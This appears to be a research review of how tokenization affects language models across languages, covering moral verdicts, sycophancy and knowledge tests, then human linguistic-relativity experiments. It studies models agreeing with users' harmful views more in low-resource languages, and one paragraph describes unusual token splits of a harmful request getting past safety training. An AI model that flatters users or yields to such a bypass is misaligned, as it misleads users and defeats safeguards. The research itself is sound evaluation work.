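Format, decision and rendering are each −log₂ of a probability. For format, it is the probability of giving any permitted answer. For decision, it is the probability of picking the correct answer, given that the answer is permitted. For rendering, it is the probability of putting the correct answer in one particular wording when several would do.

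Suppose a researcher asks whether the parents in the paternity-test story were wrong and counts "wrong" as the correct answer. The probabilities here are invented:

| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "wrong" | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Probability of "not wrong" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Probability of anything else | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Format cost (bits) | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Decision cost (bits) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
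| Total cost (bits) | 1.7 | 5.1 |

Each answer has only one wording, so no extra bits are needed to choose among wordings. The correct answer takes three times as many bits in Amharic as in the other language, but in both languages the model favours "wrong" over "not wrong" by 60 to 40. A test that makes the model choose between these two answers would therefore show no difference in its verdict between the languages.

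Schaeffer and Koyejo measured these effects in 49 trained models, including those of Altıntaş and colleagues. On four multiple-choice tests, format accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers than decision did, whether the researchers scored each option's letter or its full text. The letter results are not very informative, because all the models chose letters at chance. With the full text, decision accounted for 3 to 46 per cent of the difference, depending on the test and the set of models.

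A tokenizer could therefore make a model much worse at predicting Amharic without changing most of its verdicts. Tests in which the model writes its own answer are more prone to format problems, such as Qwen's unreadable verdict on one of Farid and colleagues' Hindi stories.

Comparing the probabilities of two answers avoids that problem, but an untrained model gives the answer with fewer tokens a higher probability, and a trained one may keep some of this bias. According to *TREX* (2026), Lesci and colleagues (2025) estimated that including a single token in the vocabulary can change the probability of the corresponding text by a factor of up to 17. If a language's word for "guilty" is one token and its word for "innocent" is several, a model could look harsh in that language because of the tokenizer's vocabulary. Labat and colleagues largely avoided this risk by scoring option labels such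 as A and B, but models as small as those in the tokenizer experiments often can't use labels.

### Splitting the same text differently

Training a model with a new tokenizer also changes what it learns from its training text. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of how text is split into tokens is therefore to keep both the model and the text fixed. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) did this in 27 languages in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*.

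Most words can be split in several ways using tokens already in the vocabulary. "Time" could be one token, or "ti" followed by "me". A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time. Ghosh and Jyothi replaced the usual split with a random alternative, or with one token per character, and gave the models six tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The table shows the percentage of their usual accuracy that the models lost.

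| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alternative split | 24 | 11 | 10 |
| One token per character | 41 | 16 | 21 |

English lost comparatively little, while languages that the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces tended to lose more. On one test, most of the loss remained when the researchers used only alternative splits whose length was within 5 per cent of the usual one, so length alone does not explain the losses.

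The models had rarely or never seen these alternative splits, however. A tokenizer may split an Odia sentence into a great many pieces, but the model was trained on those same pieces. The experiment therefore measures how much a model depends on familiar splits, rather than the harm from having many pieces. It also leaves nine languages out of the main analysis, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. These are among the languages where a tokenizer would be most likely to affect moral verdicts.

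#### The number of pieces and the place of the cuts

Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, separated the effect of the number of pieces from the effect of what the pieces represent. They trained small models to find dates and the names of people, places and organisations in Amharic news. Amharic builds many words around a root of consonants. For example, *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker") both come from *s-b-r*. Amharic letters combine a consonant with a vowel, so an ordinary tokenizer cannot split off the root as its own piece.

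The researchers built a tokenizer that gives words with the same root a shared token for that root. They compared it with a control that splits every word into the same number of tokens but assigns the root tokens at random. The tokenizer with real roots scored nearly five points out of 100 higher than the control, and a second version of the experiment, with new code and a different way of finding roots, gave almost the same result. Splitting words more finely raised scores in the first version but lowered them in the second.

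Fertility measures how many tokens a word is split into but ignores which tokens they are, so it may leave out the more important factor. Finding names in text is also very different from moral or emotional reasoning, and the scores depended partly on how the researchers labeled words made of several tokens. They could use the model's activation at the first token or the average over all of the word's tokens. This choice changed the scores of some small models by up to 13 points, more than any difference between tokenizers, but it changed the scores of two larger pretrained models by less than one point.

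#### Merging pieces in a finished model

Churchill and Skiena instead reduced the number of tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, many characters of non-Latin scripts take two or three tokens. They gave each of these characters a single new token, without retraining the model, and set its embedding to the average of the embeddings of the tokens it replaced. They then ran the same sentences through the model with the old and new tokens, averaged the last-layer activations over each sentence, and compared the two averages.

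In several languages, the last layer is similar whether a character is one token or several. The cosine similarity averaged 0.81 across 12 languages. It was 0.98 for Chinese in traditional characters, 0.87 for Hindi, 0.73 for Tamil and 0.62 for Amharic. The amount of change to the input does not explain this ranking, since new tokens made up 93 per cent of the Chinese text and 79 per cent of the Amharic.

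The researchers point out that a high cosine means little by itself, so it is hard to say how similar a sentence's old and new versions are. They suggest checking instead whether the new version is still the nearest match to the old one. The low figure for Amharic could mean that the model depends on how Amharic characters are split, or that an average of several tokens is a poor substitute for them.

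### Emotion, harm and the missing moral test

Only one of these controlled comparisons measures an emotional outcome. Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, trained two encoders from scratch on text in 13 low-resource languages. One used an ordinary shared tokenizer. In the other, words with the same meaning, such as English "eat" and Hausa *ci*, shared one vocabulary entry. This also cut average fertility from 1.89 to 1.57.

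The model with the new tokenizer scored higher at recognising emotions in text, with 57.0 instead of 55.0 on one dataset and 49.7 instead of 48.3 on another. Its hate-speech detection score was almost the same, at 69.8 instead of 69.6. The gains may not come from how the tokenizer splits words, because this model could also share what it learned about a word between languages, received an extra signal about which language it was reading, and trained at twice the learning rate. When Al Kautsar and Koto started from an already trained model instead, the differences in emotion scores shrank to less than one point. The emotion tests measure whether a model recognises the emotion that human readers saw in a text, not how warmly it would reply to the writer.

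Tokenization alone can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. Using deliberate attacks, Geh and colleagues (2025), cited by Ghosh and Jyothi, found that splitting a harmful English request in an unusual way can get it past a model's safety training, even though the text is unchanged. But they searched for splits that worked, and they tested only English. The usual split of a Swahili request is familiar to the model, and we don't yet know whether it weakens refusals. Researchers could check by splitting the same Swahili request in two ways and measuring how far each version falls along the harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues found.

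A similar question arises within English for personal names. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) links a model's unequal treatment of first names both to the groups people associate with them and to the number of tokens in each name. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) warns that researchers who swap names to test for prejudice may also be comparing names that the model represents differently. These comparisons change the name as well as its tokens, so they can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

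Nobody appears to have changed only the tokenizer and then measured a model's moral verdicts or the warmth of its replies. Some of the general-knowledge tests in these experiments include a few ethics questions, but the overall averages don't show how the models did on them.

#### Why losses in grammar or knowledge may not carry over

When a model misreads moral dilemmas, many of its verdicts can change while the overall result hardly moves. On a factual question, such as the capital of France, misreading lowers the score because there is only one right answer. Suppose a model condemns the narrator in 60 per cent of stories. With a worse tokenizer, it misreads a fifth of the stories and answers those at random. One verdict in ten then flips, but the condemnation rate falls only to 58 per cent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50). If the model instead answers "not wrong" whenever it misreads a story, the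 rate falls to 48 per cent, which could be mistaken for leniency.

Stories also repeat their important points, so a model may misread several words and still know who behaved badly. But when the verdict depends on a single suffix, splitting that one word badly could matter more than a large drop in average accuracy would suggest.

Most of the models in these experiments also had no post-training, so the results cannot show whether a tokenizer affects how well lessons from English examples carry over to other languages. To test this, researchers would have to give the same post-training to models with different tokenizers and compare their verdicts in several languages.

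Ghosh and Jyothi's method would allow a first test that takes less compute, because it needs no training. Researchers could give a trained model the same Hindi stories, split into tokens in several ways, and compare its verdicts on the stories it still understood. Unfamiliar splits probably disturb a model more than its usual ones, so unchanged verdicts would be more informative than changed ones.

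## Correlations between fertility and model behaviour

The evidence linking tokenizers to moral behaviour comes from checking whether models behave worse in languages with higher fertility. The comparison closest to moral judgment is about sycophancy.

### Agreement with users in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, using 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, translated into 37 languages besides English. In one prompt, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks whether taxation is basically theft. The researchers gave the models two prewritten replies, one that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed, and recorded which reply each model assigned the higher probability.

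They sorted the languages into 19 with plenty of text (high-resource), 14 with less (low-resource), and five that post-training data almost never includes (zero-shot): Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia. The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing reply, in per cent. The last two columns show the difference in percentage points between the zero-shot and high-resource languages.

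| | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | Gap, safety-critical topics | Gap, neutral topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 | 40.9 | 34.6 |

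Every model agreed more often in the zero-shot languages, and the gap was about as large for illegal activities, drug use, revenge and mental health treatment as for subjects like diet and entertainment. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages.

The similar size of the gap across topics also counts against the proposed explanation that fragmented words fail to trigger the refusals a model learned in post-training. Those refusals should lower agreement most on dangerous topics, so losing them should widen the gap most there. Only Sarvam-M clearly fits that pattern. An even gap suggests a more general cause, such as poor comprehension, poor translation or a measure that works differently in these languages.

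A model that cannot tell the two replies apart will choose the agreeing one about half the time, if nothing in the wording favours either. The average rate of choosing the agreeing reply across the six models rises from 27 per cent to 37 and then 48, so much of the increase could come from models guessing more often. Guessing alone cannot explain why several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70 per cent of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

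Translation quality may also follow the same order as the three groups. The translation system NLLB produced the text for 13 languages, all low-resource or zero-shot, while TowerInstruct produced it for nine, all high-resource. Two fluent annotators per language checked the translations, but the agreement statistics Shah and colleagues report measure how often the annotators agreed with each other, not translation quality.

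### The case for fertility

Shah and colleagues call fertility a strong predictor of sycophancy, especially in Mistral and Qwen. They plot the correlations but give no coefficients in the text. Their regression predicts each language's sycophancy rate from its resource group, language family and script, but doesn't include fertility or the amount of training text. Resource group alone explained roughly 30 to 70 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Adding family and script raised this to roughly 60 to 90 per cent.

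That increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because adding predictors never lowers this figure. Thirteen of the 38 languages each use a script that no other language in the set uses, so an effect of the Khmer script, for example, is almost impossible to distinguish from an effect of anything else about Khmer. Related languages are also not independent data points.

Shah and colleagues base their main argument on Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, which agreed with users about as rarely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They credit tokenizers built for Indian scripts and call this causal evidence. However, Sarvam AI writes in *Sarvam-M* that it improved an existing model, Mistral Small, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not list a new tokenizer among the steps. It did convert about a third of the fine-tuning prompts into ten Indian languages, nine of which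 are in the low-resource group.

A chart in Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* shows that Gemma 3 has lower fertility in Indian languages than Mistral Small. If Sarvam-M kept Mistral's tokenizer, it splits Indian words into more tokens than Gemma 3 does. Yet Sarvam-M's sycophancy rose no more than Gemma 3's in low-resource languages. Post-training in those languages would explain this better than fertility would.

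Odia could provide another test. Shah and colleagues count it as a zero-shot language, but Sarvam AI included it when fine-tuning Sarvam-M. If the model is much less sycophantic in Odia than in Khmer or Lao, that would be another sign that training matters.

### A score that depends on token counts

To compare the two replies, Shah and colleagues average over tokens:

score of a reply = (sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens) ÷ (number of tokens)

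If a reply's total log-probability weren't divided by its number of tokens, long replies would usually score lower than short ones, because every extra token lowers the total. But the division can also reverse a preference. Suppose a refusal has four tokens and a total of −8, and an agreeing reply has eight tokens and a total of −12. With natural logarithms, the model assigns the refusal about 55 times the probability of the agreeing reply (e⁴ ≈ 55). But the refusal scores −2 per token and the agreeing reply −1.5, so the test counts the model as sycophantic.

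Whether higher fertility distorts such a score depends on which words the tokenizer splits. The totals in the table below never change, so the model's preference between the whole replies doesn't change either.

| | Refusing reply | Agreeing reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | −8 ÷ 4 = −2 | −12 ÷ 8 = −1.5 | Sycophantic |
| Both split twice as finely | −8 ÷ 8 = −1 | −12 ÷ 16 = −0.75 | Sycophantic |
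| Only the refusal split twice as finely | −8 ÷ 8 = −1 | −12 ÷ 8 = −1.5 | Not sycophantic |

The result stays the same if the tokenizer produces twice as many tokens for both replies, but it can flip in either direction if one reply is split more finely than the other. Fertility can therefore change the score even when the model's judgment stays the same, though high average fertility alone is not enough. Token counts for each pair of replies would show whether splitting was often uneven and which reply was split more finely.

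The wording of the replies may be a bigger problem. In an example about authoritarian government, the agreeing reply repeats the user's phrases "strict authoritarian governments" and "messy democracies", while the other reply uses mostly new words. Models can often copy text even in a language they handle poorly, so a reply that repeats the prompt gains an advantage as new words become harder to predict.

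In this invented example, each reply has ten tokens, so dividing by length does not change the ranking. The numbers are log-probabilities with the minus sign removed, so the reply with the lower total ranks first.

| | Agreeing reply | Refusing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opening token ("yes" or "no") | 6 | 2 |
| Copied tokens, 0.5 each | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| New tokens in a well-known language, 1 each | 3 × 1 = 3 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
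| Total, well-known language | 12 | 10 |
| New tokens in a poorly known language, 3 each | 3 × 3 = 9 | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| Total, poorly known language | 18 | 24 |

The model gives a higher probability to opening with a refusal, by the same margin in both languages, but the test counts it as sycophantic in the language it predicts poorly. A bad tokenizer or a shortage of training text could make new words this hard to predict. Replies that differ only in a word or two, such as "I agree" and "I disagree", would largely avoid the problem.

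### Knowledge tests in African languages

*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fertility with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. The questions covered mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. The researchers fitted a line for each of ten models in each subject, which gave 50 slopes. All 50 were negative, so accuracy fell as fertility rose. Of these, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correction for multiple tests. The steepest slope was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where accuracy fell by 18.5 points for each additional token per word.

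Every model answered the same questions in the same languages, so the 50 negative slopes are not independent evidence. The paper's adjusted figures also imply that each regression used 17 languages, not 16. If the extra language is English or French, it would make the slopes steeper, because both have low fertility and abundant text.

Lundin and colleagues warn that languages with little training text tend to have high fertility, and that they did not separate the two. One comparison in their results partly does, because DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 share a tokenizer. R1, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 67.1 per cent accuracy in the African languages, while V3 averaged 54.0. In English they were less than two points apart. Better training can therefore recover much of any accuracy lost to high fertility.

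### Fragmented dates in Hausa and English

The effect of splitting words may also depend on how much text in the language a model was trained on. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on questions about dates and times in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They scored how badly a tokenizer breaks up a date, rather than its fertility. For example, a tokenizer might split the Hausa month name *Oktoba* into "O", "kt" and "oba". On date arithmetic, this score's correlation with accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English.

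Every model tokenizer the researchers list fragmented ordinary dates more on average in English than in Hausa. But the web corpus they use to compare how much text is available in each language has 300 gigabytes of English and 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa. They suggest that models encounter fragmented English dates often enough to learn to reassemble them.

The correlation of −0.97 is probably a poor guide to differences between models. Gemma 3 4B breaks up Hausa dates as much as any model listed, yet its average accuracy in Hausa, 46.3 per cent, was second only to GPT-4o's. In contrast, gpt-oss-20B, whose tokenizer breaks them up much less, scored 2.0 per cent. A regression on 285,000 individual answers is stronger evidence. In it, fragmentation lowered accuracy in Hausa and Arabic (a coefficient of −0.126) and had almost no effect in the other three languages (0.009). But two languages are too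 few to represent all those with little text, and Arabic has more than half as much text as Chinese in the same corpus.

### What remains after removing training data

If training data drives both fertility and sycophancy, they will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A partial correlation estimates how much of the relationship remains once a third factor is held constant:

partial correlation = (*r*_FS − *r*_FD × *r*_SD) ÷ √((1 − *r*_FD²) × (1 − *r*_SD²))

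Suppose fertility and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.70, and each has a correlation of −0.80 with a language's share of the training data. Controlling for data share reduces the correlation between fertility and sycophancy to (0.70 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.17. Fertility alone seems to account for 49 per cent of the variation in sycophancy (0.70²), but it accounts for only about 3 per cent of what data share leaves unexplained. With 38 independent languages, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the partial correlation would run from about −0.17 to 0.47, so there might be no relationship after controlling for data share.

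This calculation assumes that the researcher knows the true data share, not a proxy such as web share. If a proxy has a correlation of 0.75 with the true share and its errors are random, the two correlations of −0.80 shrink to −0.60. The partial correlation is then (0.70 − 0.36) ÷ 0.64, or 0.53. Fertility would appear to have a substantial effect of its own only because the proxy controls poorly for data share.

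Studies that control for data have found mixed results. In Yoo and colleagues' data, fertility predicted how closely a language's assistant direction matched the English one better than web share did, with a correlation of −0.88. Both still predicted the match when included in one regression, with standardised coefficients of −0.43 for fertility and 0.49 for web share. Only web share predicted the direction's length, which reflects how far the model's ordinary state is from role-play. Yoo and colleagues note that averaging activations over many nearly meaningless fragments could itself lower the similarity to the English direction.

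Chiu found that fertility was a highly significant predictor of scores on a multilingual knowledge test when controlling for the share of the tokenizer's vocabulary in the language's script, but not when controlling for the size of each language's Wikipedia (*p* = 0.14). The share of words that the tokenizer leaves whole predicted scores under both controls, so fertility may not be the best measure of a tokenizer's effect.

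The correlations also depend on which languages are included. In a controlled experiment, Meister and colleagues found that most correlations between tokenizer measures and prediction error changed sign when they added languages absent from training.

Fertility can be confounded with training data even within a single language. *LAMB* (2026), a study of Latin models, compared 12 tokenizers and found a correlation of −0.94 between fertility and accuracy at labelling parts of speech. But it suggests that low fertility in Latin partly reflects the text the models were trained on. The study's own model, whose tokenizer came from a different corpus, had the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models and still outscored the others.

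### Comparisons that could separate the two

Languages with high fertility and plenty of text, or low fertility and little text, would be especially informative. Chiu found that Mistral 7B's tokenizer uses 4.7 times as many tokens per character for Arabic as for English, but only 1.6 times as many for Indonesian. Malay should have a similar figure to Indonesian because the two languages are closely related and use the same script, yet Shah and colleagues class Malay as low-resource and Arabic as high-resource.

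| | Fewer tokens | More tokens |
|---|---|---|
| More text | Spanish | Arabic |
| Less text | Malay | Khmer |

If fertility drives sycophancy, Mistral should be about as sycophantic in Arabic as in Khmer, and in Malay as in Spanish. If the amount of training text drives it, Arabic should resemble Spanish and Malay should resemble Khmer. Shah and colleagues have already tested all four languages. A convincing comparison would need several unrelated languages for each combination of fertility and amount of text. It would also need figures for Mistral's own training data, which may include less Arabic than the amount on the web suggests.

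Testing Mistral Small alongside Sarvam-M would be simpler. If they share a tokenizer, any difference between them in Hindi or Tamil must come from the additional training. Researchers could also test one model in one language and check whether agreement is more common on prompts whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. This would hold the language's share of the training data constant, but researchers would have to match the prompts on how many rare words they contain, since rare words are both harder to understand and more likely to be split.

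Another option is to change the content while keeping the language the same. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 50 English prompts, 50 literal Hindi translations and 50 culturally adapted Hindi versions. Sattigeri attributes the increase in sycophancy to the cultural adaptation. Both Hindi versions use the same script and tokenizer, so fertility is unlikely to explain a difference between them if their token counts are similar.

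## Experiments on whether language shapes human perception and thought

The American linguist Edward Sapir and his student Benjamin Lee Whorf gave linguistic relativity its best-known form between the 1920s and the early 1940s. Sapir wrote that people are "very much at the mercy" of their language, and Whorf wrote that they organise a "kaleidoscopic flux of impressions" largely through the linguistic systems in their minds. Li and Gleitman (2002) point out in *Turning the tables* that Whorf cared less about what a language lets people say than about its "fashions of speaking", the ways its speakers habitually describe things.

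Some of Whorf's own examples were wrong. Inuit and Yupik dialects have no more words for snow than English does, and in 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki documented many expressions for time in Hopi, which Whorf had said had none. More seriously, Whorf mostly inferred differences in thought from differences in language. An experiment needs a separate measure of thought, such as a task that people can do without speaking. It also has to rule out other reasons two groups of speakers might differ, including schooling, surroundings and the wording of the test.

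The wording of test stories alone can mislead researchers about the effects of language. In 1981 Alfred Bloom reported that Chinese speakers interpreted hypothetical stories as hypothetical less often than English speakers did. He connected this to Chinese having no equivalent of the English subjunctive. Li and Gleitman recount that Terry Au varied the stories in 1983 and found conditions in which monolingual Chinese speakers interpreted them as hypothetical more often than English speakers did.

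### Colour

In 1984 Paul Kay and Willett Kempton compared speakers of English with speakers of Tarahumara, a language of northern Mexico that has one word for both green and blue. They showed people three chips from the range between green and blue and asked which was the most different. English speakers tended to pick the chip with a different English name, even when the chip at the other end was at least as far from the middle one, but Tarahumara speakers did not. Kay and Kempton then showed English speakers only two chips at a time, pointing out that the middle chip was greener than one neighbour and bluer than the other. People now had reason to call the middle chip both green and blue, so its name no longer favoured either choice, and the effect disappeared.

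The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed such results in 1994. He argued that when three colour chips look similar and the question has no right answer, people may reasonably use the colours' names to guess. He also found it unsurprising that people remember colours with familiar names better, since remembering both a colour and its name obviously helps.

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed a test to avoid both problems. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (lighter) and *siniy* (darker). The researchers showed people one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower two was identical to it. The question had one right answer, all the squares stayed in view, and the researchers mainly measured how quickly people answered. Afterwards, each person sorted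 the 20 blues into light and dark, or *goluboy* and *siniy*, which showed where that person drew the boundary.

Everyone did the task under three conditions: with no second task, while remembering a pattern of shaded squares in a grid, and while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number. The table gives the average response times, in milliseconds, of 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers for the most similar blues.

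| | By itself | With a pattern | With digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speakers, different names | 1,164 | 1,162 | 1,325 |
| Russian speakers, same name | 1,288 | 1,270 | 1,260 |
| English speakers, one light and one dark | 900 | 911 | 952 |
| English speakers, both light or both dark | 914 | 922 | 955 |

Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two lower squares had different Russian names than when they shared one. This advantage was nearly as large while they remembered a pattern, but disappeared while they rehearsed digits. English speakers drew the boundary between lighter and darker blues in almost the same place, but it had no reliable effect on their speed. The boundary also had no effect on Russian speakers when the blues were less alike.

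#### Why rehearsing digits matters

Researchers call this method verbal interference, because rehearsing digits occupies the inner speech that people might otherwise use to name things. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes two possible causes of the Russian advantage. Years of distinguishing the two blues might have permanently sharpened speakers' colour vision, or the words might affect each decision as people make it. Sharper vision should still help while people rehearse digits, but the advantage disappeared. This suggests that the words affect each decision as it is made, whether or not people use them deliberately.

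The same result counts against an objection in BioEd Online's *Seeing blues*, where a researcher named Brown asks whether Russians have a word for light blue because they already see it as distinct. If they already saw it that way, rehearsing digits should have made little difference.

In *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019) found that memorising colour words weakened the effect of colour categories in a tracking task, but memorising digits did not. An effect that persists while people rehearse digits might therefore still depend on words.

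#### The Russian blues retested

Even in the original data, direct comparisons between the two language groups were only just statistically significant, with *p* between 0.036 and 0.048. Russian speakers doing the task by itself were less accurate when similar blues had different names (87 per cent, compared with 93), so they may have gained some speed by being less careful. Winawer and colleagues checked for this and concluded it could not explain the pattern.

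In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the task without the digits or patterns. Their first experiment used 40 trials for each pair of colours, ten times as many as the original. They found no reliable speed advantage at the boundary among 17 Russian speakers in Aberdeen, or among 20 in Moscow in a preregistered experiment. Russian speakers did switch more sharply from one name to the other than English speakers. But the boundary between the two blues moved when the researchers showed more light or more dark blues, while the boundary between *goluboy* and green did not move.

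They suspect that the original effect came from brightness. Two dark blues can be hard to tell apart on a light background, and such pairs usually share a name, so they would raise the average response time for same-name pairs. These dark pairs would delay slow responders the most, and Winawer's Russian speakers were 147 milliseconds slower overall than the English speakers.

This explanation does not easily account for the interference results, because dark blues should be just as hard to distinguish when people are rehearsing digits as when they are remembering a pattern. The retest also gave mixed results for *goluboy* and green, where an advantage would be least surprising. Response times were shorter overall when the colours had different names, but the advantage was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for some colour pairs being harder than others. The retest may therefore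 have been too insensitive to detect a small effect. The Russian advantage is doubtful but has not been disproved, and the full design still needs to be repeated with more people and trials.

Terry Regier and Paul Kay argued in 2009 that Whorf was "half right". Colour vocabularies vary, but they follow patterns that recur around the world. Regier and Kay also thought that colour words influence perception mainly in the right half of the visual field, which sends its signals to the left side of the brain, where most people process language. Martinovic and colleagues list four papers that failed to replicate this visual-field effect, including one that Kay co-wrote.

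### Words as prior information

Another middle position treats a colour word as a clue that people use when they are unsure what they saw. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* uses a category adjustment model, in which a person combines an imperfect memory of a colour with knowledge of the category it belonged to. In its simplest form:

estimate = *w* × remembered colour + (1 − *w*) × centre of the category

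*w* = variance of the category ÷ (variance of the category + variance of the memory)

As the memory gets vaguer, *w* shrinks and the estimate moves closer to a typical example of the word. In the invented example below, colours lie on a scale from green to blue, with typical green at 40, typical blue at 80 and the boundary at 60. Each pair of colours is really 10 points apart.

| | True positions | Clear memory (*w* = 0.8) | Vague memory (*w* = 0.5) |
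|---|---|---|---|
| One green, one blue | 55 and 65 | 52 and 68 | 47.5 and 72.5 |
| Both blue | 65 and 75 | 68 and 76 | 72.5 and 77.5 |

With a clear memory, the green and the blue seem 16 points apart and the two blues 8. Those gaps become 25 and 5 when the memory is vague. People would therefore find it easier to tell colours apart when the colours have different names, even if everyone's eyesight were identical.

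The model also predicts that the advantage falls in different places for speakers of languages with different colour boundaries. Researchers have found this in memory tests with speakers of English and of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. If perception can be uncertain in the same way as memory, the model would explain why Winawer and colleagues found an effect only for the most similar blues.

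### Space

English speakers say a cup is to the left of a plate. Speakers of the Mayan language Tzeltal in Tenejapa, a hillside community in southern Mexico, would often say it is uphill or downhill of the plate, and they use the same words for south and north on flat ground. Stephen Levinson and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics compared how speakers of many languages remember the positions of objects.

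In their best-known task, a person memorises a row of toy animals on a table, turns around to face another table and is asked to recreate the row there, with the instruction to "make it the same". Suppose the animals first faced north, to the person's right. After the turn, the person can make them face right again or north again, but not both. Dutch speakers overwhelmingly preserved left and right, and Tenejapans preserved the compass direction. Other communities' choices also tended to match the way they described space.

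Li and Gleitman objected that the researchers had tested the Dutch speakers in a laboratory and the Tenejapans outdoors on their hill, near a large building. They gave English-speaking students in Philadelphia the same task and changed only the surroundings. In a bare room with the blinds down, ten students mostly preserved left and right. With the blinds up and a familiar library in view, or outdoors, about half preserved the compass direction, although the difference between the two indoor groups fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.056).

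They then put a toy pair of kissing ducks at the right-hand end of the first table, which was also its southern end. An identical toy stood on the second table, on the student's right for one group and at the southern end for the other. The first group answered like the Dutch speakers and the second like the Tenejapans (*p* = 0.003, with 20 students in each group). All the students spoke English, so this kind of difference can arise without a difference in language.

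In their reply, *Returning the tables*, Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) maintained that different languages most plausibly lead people to represent space differently. They argued that a student who makes the animals face the ducks is not thinking about north or south. When they changed the angle of the turn so that following the ducks and following the compass gave different answers, Dutch speakers followed the ducks. They also continued to preserve left and right outdoors.

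Part of the dispute arises because the instruction "make it the same" has two correct answers. With landmarks in view, 70 per cent of Li and Gleitman's students asked which answer the experimenter meant, compared with 20 per cent of those in the bare room. In 2011 Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave Tenejapans tasks with a single right answer, and the Tenejapans did at least as well on those that required left and right as on those that required compass directions. But in the same year Levinson's group found that Dutch and Namibian children did worse when told to use the strategy they didn't normally use.

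Communities clearly differ in which solution they prefer, and the preference tends to match their language, but whether the language causes the preference is less clear. People who spend their lives on one hillside may find uphill and downhill useful for both talking and remembering.

### Time

In 2001 Lera Boroditsky reported that English and Mandarin speakers think about time differently. Both languages use words such as "ahead" and "behind" for time, but Mandarin speakers also use "up" for earlier and "down" for later. She showed people objects arranged horizontally or vertically, then asked whether statements such as "March comes earlier than April" were true. English speakers answered faster after horizontal arrangements and Mandarin speakers after vertical ones, even though everyone did the test in English.

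Other researchers could not reproduce this result. In 2007 David January and Edward Kako reported six failed attempts with English speakers, and Jenn-Yeu Chen reported four with Chinese and English speakers. Chen also found that Chinese news stories used horizontal expressions for time more often than vertical ones.

Boroditsky's group used a different method in a later study, *When time stands upright*. They showed English and Mandarin speakers two pictures in turn, such as Woody Allen at different ages, and asked whether the second came earlier or later than the first. Both sets of speakers answered faster when the key for "earlier" was on the left, but only Mandarin speakers were also faster when it was at the top.

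The group also had people point to where they would place events around them, using words such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow". *The Immediate and Chronic Influence of Spatio-Temporal Metaphors on the Mental Representations* gives the results:

| | Left to right | Up and down | Front and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers (%) | 93.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Mandarin speakers (%) | 46.8 | 43.6 | 9.6 |

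In a follow-up, Mandarin speakers placed events vertically more often when the question used an up-down expression, so their answers depended on the question's wording as well as their long-term language habits.

Later studies with different tasks have mostly found that vertical timelines are more common among Mandarin speakers. *Delay discounting decisions are linked to temporal distance representations of world events* had 40 English speakers in the United States and 40 Mandarin speakers in China place historical and imagined future events on a blank canvas. The English speakers mostly arranged the events in horizontal lines, while the Mandarin speakers used the vertical dimension more. *Mental Representations of Time in English Monolinguals, Mandarin Monolinguals, and Mandarin–English Bilinguals* found a front-to-back timeline in both English and Mandarin speakers, but a vertical one only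 in Mandarin speakers.

Reading direction, as well as metaphor, could help explain the vertical pattern, since Chinese text has traditionally run from top to bottom. *The Variability of Mental Timeline in Vertical Dimension* reports that Mandarin speakers with more experience of vertical text have shown a stronger vertical pattern, and that other visual experience can also change it.

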